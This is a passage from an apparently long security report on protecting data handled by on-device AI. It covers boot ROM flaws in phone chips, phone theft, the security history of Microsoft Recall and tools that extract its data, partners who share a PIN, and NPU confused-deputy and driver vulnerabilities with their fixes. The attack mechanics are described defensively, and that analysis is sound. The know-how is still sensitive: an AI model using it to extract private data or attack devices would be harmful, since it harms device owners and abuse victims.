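MediaTek could fix its flaw because phone makers can replace the preloader, but they cannot replace a boot ROM. In April 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-25262, in the boot ROM of several Qualcomm chips. The flaw is in an emergency mode that repairers use to revive devices that no longer start. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) warns that an attacker with physical access can bypass secure boot and run any code with the highest privileges, though the attack is complex.

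Kaspersky reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025. Qualcomm has promised to fix it in future chips, but nobody can repair the ones already made, according to Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026). The flaw affects seven chip series. The phone chips among them date from the mid-2010s, and the others are in devices such as payment terminals, medical monitors and car control units, which often stay in use much longer than phones.

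This flaw is most useful to an attacker who plants code on the phone and then returns it, because the owner will enter the PIN while that code is running. Kaspersky's examples include repair shops, customs checks, and phones that disappear and then turn up again. A thief who keeps the phone never gets the owner to enter the PIN. An ordinary restart may not remove the code, so Kaspersky advises worried owners to take out the battery or let it run flat. It could not confirm that the code can survive a complete loss of power.

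The Dimensity 7300 also has a boot ROM weakness, separate from the USB flaw. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how researchers opened a phone and fired electromagnetic pulses at the chip as it started. A well-timed pulse can make a processor skip an instruction, such as a security check. Between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded, and each took about a second, so the researchers typically needed 2 to 17 minutes to gain complete control of the chip. They used laboratory equipment that most street thieves don't have, but someone who buys stolen phones for their data might.

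MediaTek replied that such attacks are out of scope, because it designs the chip for consumer products and "not for applications such as finance". That is a legitimate exclusion for an inexpensive chip, but people do their banking on these phones, and a phone maker that uses the chip inherits the exclusion. If the maker wants to promise that data on a stolen phone is safe, it has to either add a secure element or promise protection only against thieves who lack access to a laboratory.

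### Thieves who sell phones and thieves who read them

The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated that 78,000 people had a phone or bag snatched in the year to March 2024, about two and a half times as many as the year before. The Metropolitan Police counted about 80,000 phones stolen in London in 2024. Neither figure measures how many of the thieves wanted the data.

Many thieves clearly want the hardware. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. A thief who sells to such a gang gets paid for the handset and doesn't need to unlock it. He wants a phone that the next owner can use, or at least one with a good screen and camera to sell as parts.

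The other kind of thief wants the owner's accounts and data. He may grab the phone while it is unlocked, or watch the owner enter the PIN and then steal the phone. The MediaTek flaw would also let him into a locked phone without any preparation. If copying a phone's data takes a minute, a dealer in stolen phones could also search each one for wallets and passwords before selling it.

### What AI features add to the loss

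AI features can make a copied phone more valuable to a thief because they gather and condense what is on it. An assistant may store summaries of messages and calls, and a search feature may keep an index of photos and documents. A thief can use these to go straight to a bank letter or a melanoma diagnosis instead of looking through thousands of files. A summary may also remain after the owner has deleted the original message, and a stored history of the screen would reveal even more.

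An assistant that can send email or make purchases from the owner's accounts adds a different kind of risk, because it needs login tokens that the services accept without a password. On a phone with the MediaTek flaw, tying these tokens to the secure hardware does not protect them, since the attacker can also recover the contents of the Keystore. Requiring a fingerprint before a payment may also fail, because phones commonly prove to a service that the check took place by signing a message with a Keystore key. The service would need to confirm large payments on another device and cancel the assistant's tokens as soon as the owner reports the theft.

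The flaw also exposes an AI model that a developer has encrypted with a key tied to the device. This is more useful to the phone's owner than to a thief. The owner can attack her own phone, decrypt the model without rooting Android, and share the weights with anyone. A developer could instead send the key from a server each time the app starts and never store it on the phone. The copied storage would then not contain the key, but the app would no longer work offline.

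### Which thief each defence stops

Apple's Activation Lock and Google's factory reset protection are meant to make stolen phones harder to resell. After someone erases a phone, it won't work again without the previous owner's account. This lowers the price of stolen phones, though thieves can still sell the parts, and it doesn't protect the data.

Theft detection is meant to protect a phone that is snatched while unlocked. Android's version uses the motion sensors and an on-device AI model to recognise a snatch followed by running, cycling or driving away, and then locks the screen. It doesn't help if the thief has already seen the PIN or only wants to sell the handset. It also doesn't help with the phone on the café table, which was already locked when the thief picked it up.

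Delays on account changes limit what a thief who knows the PIN can do. With Apple's Stolen Device Protection, an iPhone away from familiar places requires a face or fingerprint before it shows saved passwords. To change the account password, the user must also wait an hour and then pass a second check. The wait gives the owner time to report the phone as lost. It also hinders resale, because a thief who could change the account password could turn off Activation Lock. The thief can still use the PIN to open any app that doesn't have its own lock, including one that shows medical photos.

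Automatic restart protects against someone whose tool works on phones in the after-first-unlock state. iPhone and Android have the same three-day timer. That delay is too long to stop police, but stolen phones often change hands several times and may take weeks to reach a buyer with such a tool. A thief who knows the PIN can unlock the phone again, and one who sells handsets won't notice the restart.

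None of these measures stops the MediaTek attack, because they all depend on software that isn't running when the phone is off. Automatic restart clears keys from memory, but this attacker doesn't need them. The owner's best protection is to install the maker's fix and, until it arrives, to use a long password instead of a PIN. On phones with a secure element, the skin app's developer can also use Android's StrongBox feature to keep the app's keys there. If the app encrypts its photos with such a key, the MediaTek root alone should not be enough to read them.

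## Shared use: Microsoft Recall on a family computer

A secure element can stop a thief from guessing a PIN, but it can't keep out a husband, daughter or flatmate who already knows the PIN. Several people may use a family computer with the owner's agreement, sometimes through the same account. The more the computer has stored, the more they can find out about each other, and Microsoft's Recall stores a great deal.

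Recall is a feature of Windows 11 for Copilot+ PCs, which have a fast NPU. Every few seconds it saves a picture of the screen, called a snapshot. AI models on the computer analyse the text and images in each snapshot so that the user can find it again with a vague description such as "the blue sofa". In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft compares this to a "photographic memory" and promises that the snapshots stay on the device. An attacker therefore has no server to break into, but the family computer holds a record of nearly everything the user has looked at.

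Suppose the woman with the skin app reads her dermatologist's letter on the family computer, discusses it with a friend on the encrypted messaging app Signal, and then deletes both the letter and the messages. A relative who later looked through the computer would probably find little unless Recall had been running, in which case a search for "melanoma" might be enough to bring up screenshots of what she deleted.

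### The design of May 2024

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran the software before its release and reported in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* that it copied the text from every screenshot into an ordinary database file in the user's folder, as plain text. Several days of work took up only about 90 kilobytes, so an attacker could send months of this text over the internet in seconds. Messages stayed in the database after the user deleted them or a messaging app deleted them automatically. Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome, and it recorded financial information.

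The computer did encrypt all its storage but, as on a phone, that doesn't keep out someone who has logged in or any program they run. Beaumont showed this with a widely available infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and other data in bulk. Microsoft's security software for businesses detected it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then his Recall data had been stolen. Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist in Zürich, released a tool called TotalRecall to demonstrate the same weakness. It copied a day's screenshots in two seconds at most, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*.

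Windows opened these files only to programs with a particular app identity. *Working your way Around an ACL* (2024), by James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero, describes two ways that any program the user ran could get around this restriction without administrator rights. The program could obtain the identity from AIXHost.exe, a part of Recall that was already running, or it could change the files' permissions, because the files belonged to the user.

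Recall was also on by default. The journalist Tom Warren found no way to turn it off during set-up, which offered only a box to open the settings afterwards. Michael Tsai quotes him in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (2024), a collection of reactions that Tsai updated until April 2025.

On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, to encrypt the search index, and to require Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it restricted the preview to volunteers in its testing programme. In October it delayed that preview too, according to Engadget's *Microsoft is rolling out its controversial Recall feature to Windows Insiders*.

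### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a much stronger design. Recall saves nothing until the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows.

Once turned on, Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. A security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) protects the keys, which are tied to the user's Windows Hello identity. Someone who copies the files to another computer, or opens them from another account, should get only encrypted data.

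The keys work only inside a VBS enclave, a kind of TEE. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, sets aside memory that neither an administrator nor the Windows kernel can read. Recall decrypts and searches the snapshots there. Its search index consists of vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or picture. These can reveal private information, so Recall encrypts them too.

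The user signs in with Windows Hello to search the history. Users must register a face or fingerprint to set up Recall, but afterwards they can also use a PIN. Microsoft kept the PIN as a fallback so that people with a damaged sensor would not lose their history. The authorisation expires after a time, and Recall limits the rate of requests to make bulk copying harder. The enclave releases the results to a display program, which runs outside the enclave and which Microsoft's design treats as untrusted.

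Other controls limit what Recall saves. A filter, on by default, looks for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. Users can exclude particular apps and websites, set how long Recall keeps its history, and delete everything from a chosen period, app or website. An icon near the clock shows when Recall is saving snapshots.

Microsoft began releasing this version to Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, as reported in Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out*. A year later, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). Microsoft still promotes Recall, and Windows Latest's *Microsoft says 2026 is the moment for AI PCs* (2026) describes a February marketing campaign that presents it as a reason to buy a new computer.

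### Gaps in the filter

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested the filter in December 2024, while the redesign was still in preview. It worked on two shopping sites but missed card and social security numbers elsewhere. Beaumont tried Recall again in April 2025 and found the set-up and security better. But according to a summary in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, Recall still captured credit card numbers and Signal chats, and apps could not opt out. That month the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable Recall, as GeekWire reports.

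Even if this filter worked perfectly, it would not protect the dermatologist's letter, because Microsoft does not list medical information among the things it covers. Software can look for the fixed format of a card number, but a diagnosis can be worded in many ways.

In May 2025, Signal's Windows app began blocking Recall by default. The app marks its window as protected content, a Windows setting intended for films and other copyrighted material, and Recall does not save windows marked this way. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, Signal complained that Microsoft had left it no other option, and warned that the setting can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some disabled people need. Users can therefore turn it off, but if the woman's friend does so, Recall on the friend's computer can save the woman's messages. A vendor that records the screen should give apps a way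 to opt out that doesn't interfere with accessibility tools.

### Malware running as the user

In the first design, malware could copy the whole history as soon as it was running in the user's account. The redesign forces it to wait until the user opens Recall and signs in, at least for most of the data.

Hagenah demonstrated this in 2026 with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. He did not break the encryption, and he calls the enclave "rock solid". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that he targeted the program that displays the timeline. That program, AIXHost.exe, is the one whose identity Forshaw had borrowed two years earlier, and it lacks the protections that would stop another of the user's programs from loading code into it. Once the user signs in with Windows Hello, Hagenah's code can collect the decrypted screenshots and text with only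 an ordinary user's rights. He could also extract screenshots, read some metadata and delete Recall data without any sign-in. Beaumont confirmed the problem, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*.

The redesign is still a big improvement, as Ars Technica acknowledged in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*. Malware that runs for a few seconds and then deletes itself will probably miss most of the history, but malware that stays for weeks only has to wait for the user to look something up in Recall.

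Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case four weeks later, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design.

### A relative with their own account

In Recall's first design, separate accounts did not keep family members out of each other's data. In an article excerpted in Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*, Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica describes opening one user's Recall data from another account with administrator rights. After clicking through one User Account Control prompt, which asks people to confirm actions that need administrator rights, he could see every screenshot and the database. Beaumont points out that Microsoft itself does not consider User Account Control a security boundary. He also said that the data could be accessed without administrator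 rights, but he held back the details to give Microsoft time to respond.

The redesign works best against a relative who logs in to their own account. The relative does not have the woman's Windows Hello identity, and the enclave keeps her keys from administrators as well. Hagenah's 2026 tool does not change this, because it has to run in the account of the person whose history it copies.

A relative with administrator rights can still install malware that starts in the woman's account whenever she logs in, then wait for her to open Recall. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Administrator Protection, a replacement for User Account Control that grants administrator rights only when a task needs them. It makes it harder for malware to gain those rights silently, although Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* reports nine ways around it, all of which Microsoft has since fixed. It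 cannot stop a relative who is entitled to use administrator rights. The woman is much safer if the relative has a standard account.

### A partner who knows the PIN

A partner who knows the woman's PIN doesn't need malware. With the first design, he could unlock the computer, open Recall and search. The redesigned Recall requires him to sign in again, but he can enter the same PIN and read her letter.

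If Recall is off, he may be able to turn it on, register his own face or fingerprint if necessary, and come back a week later. Making it opt-in protects people only if the person who agrees to it is the person whose screen it records. If the whole family uses one account, whoever turns Recall on decides for everyone.

Freed, Palmer and colleagues studied attackers like this in *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018). They spoke to 39 survivors of intimate partner abuse and 50 professionals who work on such cases, including lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks they heard about were technically simple. The abuser often knew the victim's passwords, could guess them or forced her to reveal them. In some cases he had bought the device or controlled the family's account with the phone company. The researchers call this attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who has logged in as an authorised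 user and does harm through the ordinary user interface.

The interviews took place years before Recall existed, so they show how abusers behave but not how often anyone misuses Recall. Recall would suit this attacker well, who usually has little time and can normally see only what is still on the device. A searchable history lets him look through weeks of activity in a few minutes, including messages the victim deleted because she expected him to look. The writer Charlie Stross warned in June 2024 that abusers could use Recall to check whether a victim was seeking help. Privacy specialists had also told Beaumont they were extremely worried about such households.

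Sharing a device is often normal and harmless, which makes it difficult to design against this attacker. *Digital Privacy Challenges with Shared Mobile Phone Use in Bangladesh* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) draws on 72 people whose families shared phones. Some did so to save money, but sharing was also an established social custom, and power within the family affected whose data stayed private. Sambasivan and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, found similar expectations among women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Relatives regularly borrowed the women's phones and sometimes monitored them. Few of the women could refuse to share, so they locked individual apps, deleted particular messages or searches, used private modes, or avoided some activities on the phone. The first version of Recall would have defeated many of these precautions, because it kept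 what people deleted and recorded browsing in Chrome's private mode.

### Does someone with the user's credentials belong in the threat model?

Many security engineers would leave both the malware and the partner out of the threat model. The blog post *Recall* (2024) gives the technical reason: conventional operating systems separate users from each other but do not separate one user's programs from each other. Malware in the woman's account can already read her browser history and other local data, so the post raises the question of whether Recall makes a fundamental difference or only adds to what an attacker gets. Zac Bowden of Windows Central criticised Recall's weak protection in 2024 but found the outrage somewhat overblown, because malware can read all of a user's files while the user is logged in.

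Microsoft has long applied a similar principle to reports of security flaws. Its *Dubious security vulnerability* (2022) discusses a person who had found a way to read a protected folder of installed apps and claimed they could steal an administrator's data. Microsoft rejected the report because the person had shown only that they could read files in the folder. Without some rule of this kind, a vendor would have to treat everything a logged-in user can do as a flaw.

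Recall weakens the argument because it creates data that would not otherwise exist. As Tsai replied to Bowden, Recall can give malware access to information that the user deleted or only ever saw on the screen. Beaumont adds that criminals using infostealers collect data from so many victims that they rarely look at each one, so a ready-made database in the same format on every computer saves them a lot of work.

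Microsoft's own description of the redesign also covers malware in the user's account. Microsoft says the time limit on each authorisation restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's sign-in, which is how Hagenah's tool works. Microsoft can fairly answer that "restricts" doesn't mean "prevents", and that it had described the display program as untrusted from the start. But customers who read that passage would reasonably expect more protection than they got. When Microsoft says that something is not a vulnerability, it is telling researchers which reports it will act on, so a family can't rely on that statement to decide whether Recall is safe to use.

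The partner is harder to defend against, because software cannot distinguish between two people who enter the same PIN. Microsoft's description of the redesign covers malware, administrators and other Windows users, but not someone who shares the user's PIN. Android's threat model includes this person in class T.P4. A vendor cannot block him, but it decides how much history the device keeps and whether the victim can tell that someone has read it. It should therefore list the partner as an adversary and aim to limit what he finds.

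### Limiting what a partner can find

A short default retention period helps victims who never change a setting. The first version of Recall kept deleted messages indefinitely. The redesign lets users choose a limit, but someone who doesn't know that Recall is on won't choose one. A one-week default would be long enough to find most lost documents, and it would leave a partner far less to search than a year of snapshots.

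The victim also needs to know that the computer is recording. Recall's icon helps, although Beaumont found a way to disable it in the 2024 version. The icon doesn't show whether somebody has read the history. Windows could show when someone last searched the history, and could notify the user for several days after anyone turns Recall on, so that a partner couldn't hide this from the victim by dismissing a single message.

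She should be able to delete history quickly, because she may have only a moment. She should also be able to delete a single item, because a partner may become suspicious if the whole history disappears. Recall already lets users delete everything from one app or website. But an abuser can also use deletion to destroy evidence. Hagenah found that a program could delete Recall data without any sign-in. Microsoft could stop malware from doing this, but a partner with the PIN could still delete the history.

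Separate accounts with different PINs give the best protection, as long as the partner does not have administrator rights. But some people cannot refuse to share their PIN, and a partner may notice a sudden change and react violently. Defaults that apply to everyone are safer for them. If Recall left out medical portals and abuse helpline websites on every computer, a partner could not infer anything from their absence in the history. Microsoft could also let users require a face or fingerprint every time, though this would help only if someone with the PIN could not register their own.

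Microsoft is testing Context Vault, an app that stores far less than Recall. According to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, from October 2026, users would have to install it from the Microsoft Store. It offers a similar AI search but takes no regular screenshots and searches only what the user has added, so it would contain the dermatologist's letter only if someone had put it there.

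## Malicious apps: attacks through the AI accelerator

The makers of a malicious app can work from another continent and attack a million devices almost as easily as one, whereas a partner who knows the PIN has to be near the computer. Their app starts with few rights, because Android runs each app as a separate user with private files. The app has to get around that separation to read the skin app's photos. An AI accelerator can provide a way, because it reads and writes main memory on behalf of every app that uses it.

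### How hostile code gets onto a device

Google scans apps before it lists them in its Play store, but some malware gets through, for example by downloading its harmful part after the scan. Android users can also install apps directly from a website, a message or another store, where the checks may be weaker or absent. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues explain in *The Doom of Device Drivers* that Android puts apps from all these sources in the same security category, called "untrusted app". A malicious game can therefore reach the same drivers whether or not it came from the Play store.

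Hostile code can also arrive inside a legitimate app. Developers often include other companies' libraries, for instance to show adverts or count users, and this code runs with all the app's permissions. If the skin app contained a hostile advertising library, the library could read the photos without attacking anything. The same library in a puzzle game would have no valuable data to read, so it would have to attack the phone itself, as a malicious app does.

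The last route is to install malware before the device is sold. The largest known case is BadBox 2.0. Its operators bought cheap hardware, rebranded it and added malicious code to the firmware or to apps, according to Dataconomy's *Badbox 2.0 malware is infecting a million Android devices right now* (2025). They also spread more than 200 infected apps, mostly through unofficial stores and often as copies of apps from Google Play. By March 2025 the malware was on about a million devices. Digital Watch's *Android malware infects millions of devices globally* later reported that millions were infected, that Google had taken legal action and that the FBI had advised people to disconnect suspicious devices.

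BadBox 2.0 has outlasted these efforts. In January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind it, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). By then the criminals who run another botnet (a network of infected devices under one operator's control), Kimwolf, had shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BadBox 2.0's control panel, so two gangs may have had access to the same household TV boxes at once. In June 2026 Krebs on Security reported that the Popa botnet had made millions of TV boxes relay other people's internet traffic for four years. Researchers linked Popa to NetNut, a service owned by a publicly traded Israeli company.

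Most of the BadBox devices are TV boxes, but ngCERT (2025), Nigeria's computer emergency team, also lists tablets, digital photo frames and phones. It warns that the malware is hard to remove because it is part of the firmware. A factory reset normally leaves the firmware in place. Secure boot doesn't help if the company that signs the firmware added the malware or signed it without noticing. A vendor that buys finished devices from a contractor should therefore inspect the firmware it receives.

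Malware built into the firmware may already have more rights than any app, so it has little need to attack an accelerator. Attackers who arrive by another route start with only an app's rights, so they have much more to gain from attacking it.

### One app's request for another app's data

A confused deputy is a highly privileged component that someone with low privileges tricks into misusing its access. An accelerator can become one because it can access a lot of memory and takes instructions from apps.

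Suppose the malicious game and the skin app are running on the same device. Each has a buffer, a stretch of memory for its data. Each also sends commands to the NPU, with the memory addresses where the NPU should read the input and write the answer.

In slides for an earlier talk, Danduri and Machiry trace this path on an NXP chip. Software inside the app writes the commands into memory that the app, the kernel and the NPU share. The driver then submits them to the NPU. On the main processor, each app has its own page table, which translates the app's addresses into physical ones. The game's table has no entry for the skin app's memory. The NPU, however, has a single table for all apps and no record of which app sent a command.

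With simple numbers for the addresses, the path looks like this:

```
game --> driver --> NPU --> shared table --> memory

     1000-1999   the game's buffer
     5000-5999   the skin app's photo
```

A normal command from the game might have the NPU read its input at address 1000 and write the answer at 1500. A malicious command could instead give 5000, the photo's address, as the input. The shared table covers both buffers, so the NPU reads the photo and writes the data into the game's buffer, where the game can read it. The game could also have the NPU write to 5000, which would change the photo before the skin model analyses it. If the table covers kernel memory as well, the game can use the NPU to change the kernel and take over the whole device.

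The missing step is a check that the app that sent the command is allowed to use every address in it. The driver could check this before it submits the command, or the accelerator could check it before it accesses the memory. Either way, the check has to compare the addresses with the sender's own buffers. In the example, the shared table has an entry for 5000 too, so confirming that an address is in the table is not enough. A correct check would allow 1000 and 1500 and refuse 5000.

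The design on the slides leaves out this check for speed. It lets apps communicate with the NPU as directly as possible, because each trip through the kernel takes time. It also opens whole regions of memory to the chip instead of adding small pieces as needed. According to the slides, protecting the kernel's memory would still leave apps exposed to each other.

An attacker could start from a small bug in a legitimate app instead of using a malicious one. According to the slides, corrupting four bytes of an app's memory was enough for the demonstration.

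### Six of seven accelerators

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers had to learn how each accelerator handles memory, which companies often don't publish. They built DeputyHunt, which collects this information with the help of a large language model. The tool combines static analysis, which examines code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the software as it runs. They then used the results to work out whether a confused-deputy attack was feasible on each chip.

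Danduri and Machiry examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, Amazon Web Services and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that it affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425.

The 100 million devices have an affected accelerator, but an attacker still has to get code onto each one, and how hard that is depends on the device. On a device with an app store, such as a phone, the attacker only has to persuade someone to install a malicious app, such as a game. But Apple, MediaTek, Qualcomm and Samsung, whose chips are in most phones, are not among the seven companies, so the study gives little idea of how many phones are affected. Several of the seven sell chips for cameras, cars and industrial machines. The owner of a security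 camera rarely installs apps on it, so an attacker would more likely start from a flaw in a program already on the camera, such as the one that accepts network connections.

As a defence, the researchers propose validating the accelerator's memory accesses on demand. In tests with gem5-SALAM, a program that simulates accelerators, this validation slowed work by about 15%.

That figure varies widely between programs. Danduri and Machiry report that the check added 0.56% to a matrix multiplication, 15.71% to a Fourier transform and 47.46% to MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network designed for phones. This is probably because a matrix multiplication uses each number many times once loaded, while MobileNetV2 does less work on each number and so accesses memory more often.

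MobileNetV2 is the closest of these to the skin app's model, so a vendor of photo apps should plan for a slowdown well above 15%. A user would hardly notice if a diagnosis took 30 milliseconds instead of 20, but a car that has to analyse every frame from several cameras may not have the extra time. These results are simulated, and a real chip could do better or worse.

### Samsung: values that change after the check

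The confused-deputy attack can work even when the driver has no bugs. Earlier attacks on phone accelerators exploited driver bugs that gave the attacker direct control of the kernel.

In August 2020, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero reported several flaws in the driver for Samsung's NPU. Any app could open the driver, which did not properly check the data it received. Brandon Azad, a colleague who had previously worked almost entirely on iPhones, used one of the flaws to gain control of the kernel on a Galaxy S10.

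One flaw arose because the app, the kernel and the NPU share the memory that holds the AI model. The driver counted the parts of the model to work out how much space it needed, then read the count again while copying information about each part into that space. An app could raise the count between the two readings, which made the driver write past the end of the space. Azad estimated that a simple attempt would succeed about a quarter of the time. A failed attempt did not crash the phone, so an attacker could keep trying.

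Samsung fixed the flaw, CVE-2020-28343, in November 2020 and restricted access to the driver. But a similar mistake later appeared in the NPU's firmware, the software that runs on the accelerator itself. *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Samsung had added checks for out-of-range values to both the kernel and the firmware. However, the firmware relied on the kernel's check for one value, then read that value again from shared memory, so an app could change it in between. This flaw, CVE-2023-42483, let the researchers run their own code on the NPU, where the firmware lacked common defences such as a randomised memory layout.

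The fix for both flaws is to copy the value into memory that the app cannot change, check the copy, and use only the copy afterwards. The check in the two-buffer example needs the same fix. If the game can still edit its command after the driver has approved it, the game can replace 1000 with 5000 before the NPU reads the command.

Attackers have used at least one flaw in Samsung's NPU driver against real phones. The flaw, CVE-2022-22265, affected phones with certain Samsung Exynos chips and Android 9 to 12. NVD's *CVE-2022-22265* (2022), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the flaw is in the official catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Samsung fixed it in January 2022, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to the catalogue in September 2023, according to WA SOC's *Samsung Mobile Devices Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2023).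 The listing doesn't identify the attackers or their victims.

Zhang and colleagues also list five flaws from 2022 and 2023 in the software for Apple's Neural Engine. One of them, like the Samsung flaws, occurs because the system reads a value twice.

### Qualcomm: a driver that few apps needed

In late 2020 a researcher at GitHub, the code-hosting company, reported three flaws in Qualcomm's NPU driver, which is separate from the adsprpc driver that Cellebrite attacked in Serbia. GitHub's *Fall of the machines* explains how an ordinary app could combine the three flaws to take full control of a Samsung Galaxy A71.

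The main flaw was a race between two processors. An app could give the NPU a job and close its connection to the driver without waiting for the result. The driver then freed its record of the app while the NPU was still working. When the NPU finished, the kernel delivered the result using the freed record, a use-after-free error like the one in adsprpc. Programmers usually prevent races with locks, but these work between programs on the same processor, and the NPU was a separate chip.

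The second flaw came from a single wrong character in the code. An app that asked for performance data received kernel memory addresses instead, which help an attacker plan the next step. The researcher noticed this by chance while trying to use the feature. Anyone who had checked the feature's output should have seen that the data was wrong, so the researcher concluded that Qualcomm had probably not tested the driver well.

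Samsung phones with Qualcomm chips let any app open the NPU driver. Yet on the Galaxy A71, even Qualcomm's own Android service for neural networks did not appear to use the NPU, so the phone's owner may have been exposed to the driver's flaws without benefiting from it. Google's Pixel phones contained the same driver but had their own accelerator, so Google allowed only programs with root privileges to open the driver. The flaws did not affect Pixel phones.

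Qualcomm took about seven months to publish a fix for the main flaw and about ten for the other two. Long delays are common for other drivers too. Maar and colleagues examined the software of 131 recent Android devices from seven manufacturers. Besides the graphics driver, they found 11 drivers that ordinary apps could open on at least some of the devices, including drivers for AI coprocessors, signal processors and image decoders. In December 2024, 59.1% of the devices still had at least one highly critical flaw for which a fix existed. Fixes took more than twice as long to reach devices with MediaTek chips as to reach those with Qualcomm chips.

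The researchers inferred most of this from missing patches and triggered only five of the flaws on a real device, all in the signal-processor driver. But they could check for only 21 of the 50 known flaws, so the real share of vulnerable devices may be higher. An attacker who wants to reach many phones at once can wait for a chip maker to publish a fix, study it, and target the phones that have not received it.

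### Google's EdgeTPU in 2026

Pixel phones avoided the Qualcomm flaws because they use Google's own accelerator, the EdgeTPU, but it has flaws too. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2026), published on 16 June, lists three that let an attacker gain higher privileges through the EdgeTPU. Google rated CVE-2026-0153 critical, CVE-2026-0150 high and CVE-2026-0137, which is in the chip's kernel driver, moderate. Most of the other critical flaws in the bulletin are in the modem and the software for calls, where an attacker may not need an app on the phone. Google rated only one other privilege-escalation flaw in the bulletin critical.

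The security company CertiK found the two more serious EdgeTPU flaws. CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* explains that the flaws have different causes but both involve the interface between Android and the chip. An attacker might be able to run unauthorised operations on the EdgeTPU or read data stored there, which could matter for functions such as face recognition. CertiK sells security checks and uses the flaws to argue that companies need more of them, but Google also rated the flaws as serious.

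Neither company has published the technical details. The flaws could be coding errors like those in Samsung's driver, or the chip could have accepted requests it should have refused. Danduri and Machiry's study included Google, but no public information connects the study to these two flaws. Google's bulletin does not mention any attacks that used them. Supported Pixel phones are protected from all three EdgeTPU flaws once they show a security patch level of 5 June 2026 or later.

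### Comparing the remedies

A vendor can restrict access to the driver, use hardware to limit which memory the accelerator can access, validate each request, or write safer drivers. These measures protect against different attacks.

| Remedy | Bugs in the driver | Confused-deputy requests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict which apps can open the driver | Keeps ordinary apps away from them | Blocks direct requests from ordinary apps | Apps that need the accelerator must go through another program |
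| Give each app its own table in the memory-management hardware | Little protection | Blocks access to other apps' memory | Changing tables takes time, and some chips lack the hardware |
| Validate each request | Little protection | Blocks them, even with a shared table | About 15% slower in simulation, and much more for some models |
| Write and test the driver more carefully | Removes many of them | No protection if the driver was designed without the check | Old drivers remain in use for years |

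Restricting access to the driver is the easiest and quickest measure, and GitHub's researcher recommended it to phone makers. On the Galaxy A71, users would apparently have lost nothing. Where apps do need the accelerator, a system service can open the driver for them, as Android's neural network service does. The app gives the service a model and some data, and the service writes the commands. But the service has to check what it receives. If it passes on an app's addresses unchecked, the game can make the same hostile request through the service.

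The memory-management hardware, the SMMU, can stop the attack in the two-buffer example only if the NPU uses a separate table for each app, so that address 5000 has no entry while the NPU is working for the game. But an NPU moves so much data that translating every address can slow it down. Removing old entries also takes time, so Linux may postpone it, and until the entries are removed, a device can still reach memory that should be closed to it. The SMMU's software can also have flaws, such as CVE-2026-0133, which Google rated high severity in its June bulletin.

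Validating requests suits chips that are already on the market and cannot use separate tables. The check is easier to add to the driver, because device makers can update it. But the driver must find every address in a command, and some companies keep the command format secret. Danduri and Machiry's slides suggest that those companies may have to disclose it. Alternatively, the accelerator's firmware can confirm each memory region with the main processor. This avoids interpreting the commands beforehand, but it requires sound firmware, which Samsung's accelerator lacked.

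Safer code would have prevented many of the driver flaws. A programming language such as Rust, which prevents most uses of freed memory, would have made Qualcomm's main error less likely, but it does not by itself stop an app from changing a value in shared memory after the driver has checked it. Basic tests would probably have caught the wrong character in Qualcomm's code. None of the four remedies deals with side channels, such as a chip's power use.

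A vendor should start by blocking driver access for every app that doesn't need it, since this reduces the danger from undiscovered flaws. For the next chip, it should ask the supplier for a separate table for each app and test whether the NPU blocks an app from using another app's addresses. If the supplier can't provide this, the vendor should validate requests and measure the overhead with the models its customers use.

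The skin app's developer can do much less. Running the model on the main processor would keep the photo out of the NPU's shared table, unless the device opens all memory to the NPU. The app would be slower and use more battery, and a bug in the NPU's driver would still expose it, because the game can attack the driver whether or not the skin app uses it.

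## Untrusted content: messages and screens that the AI reads

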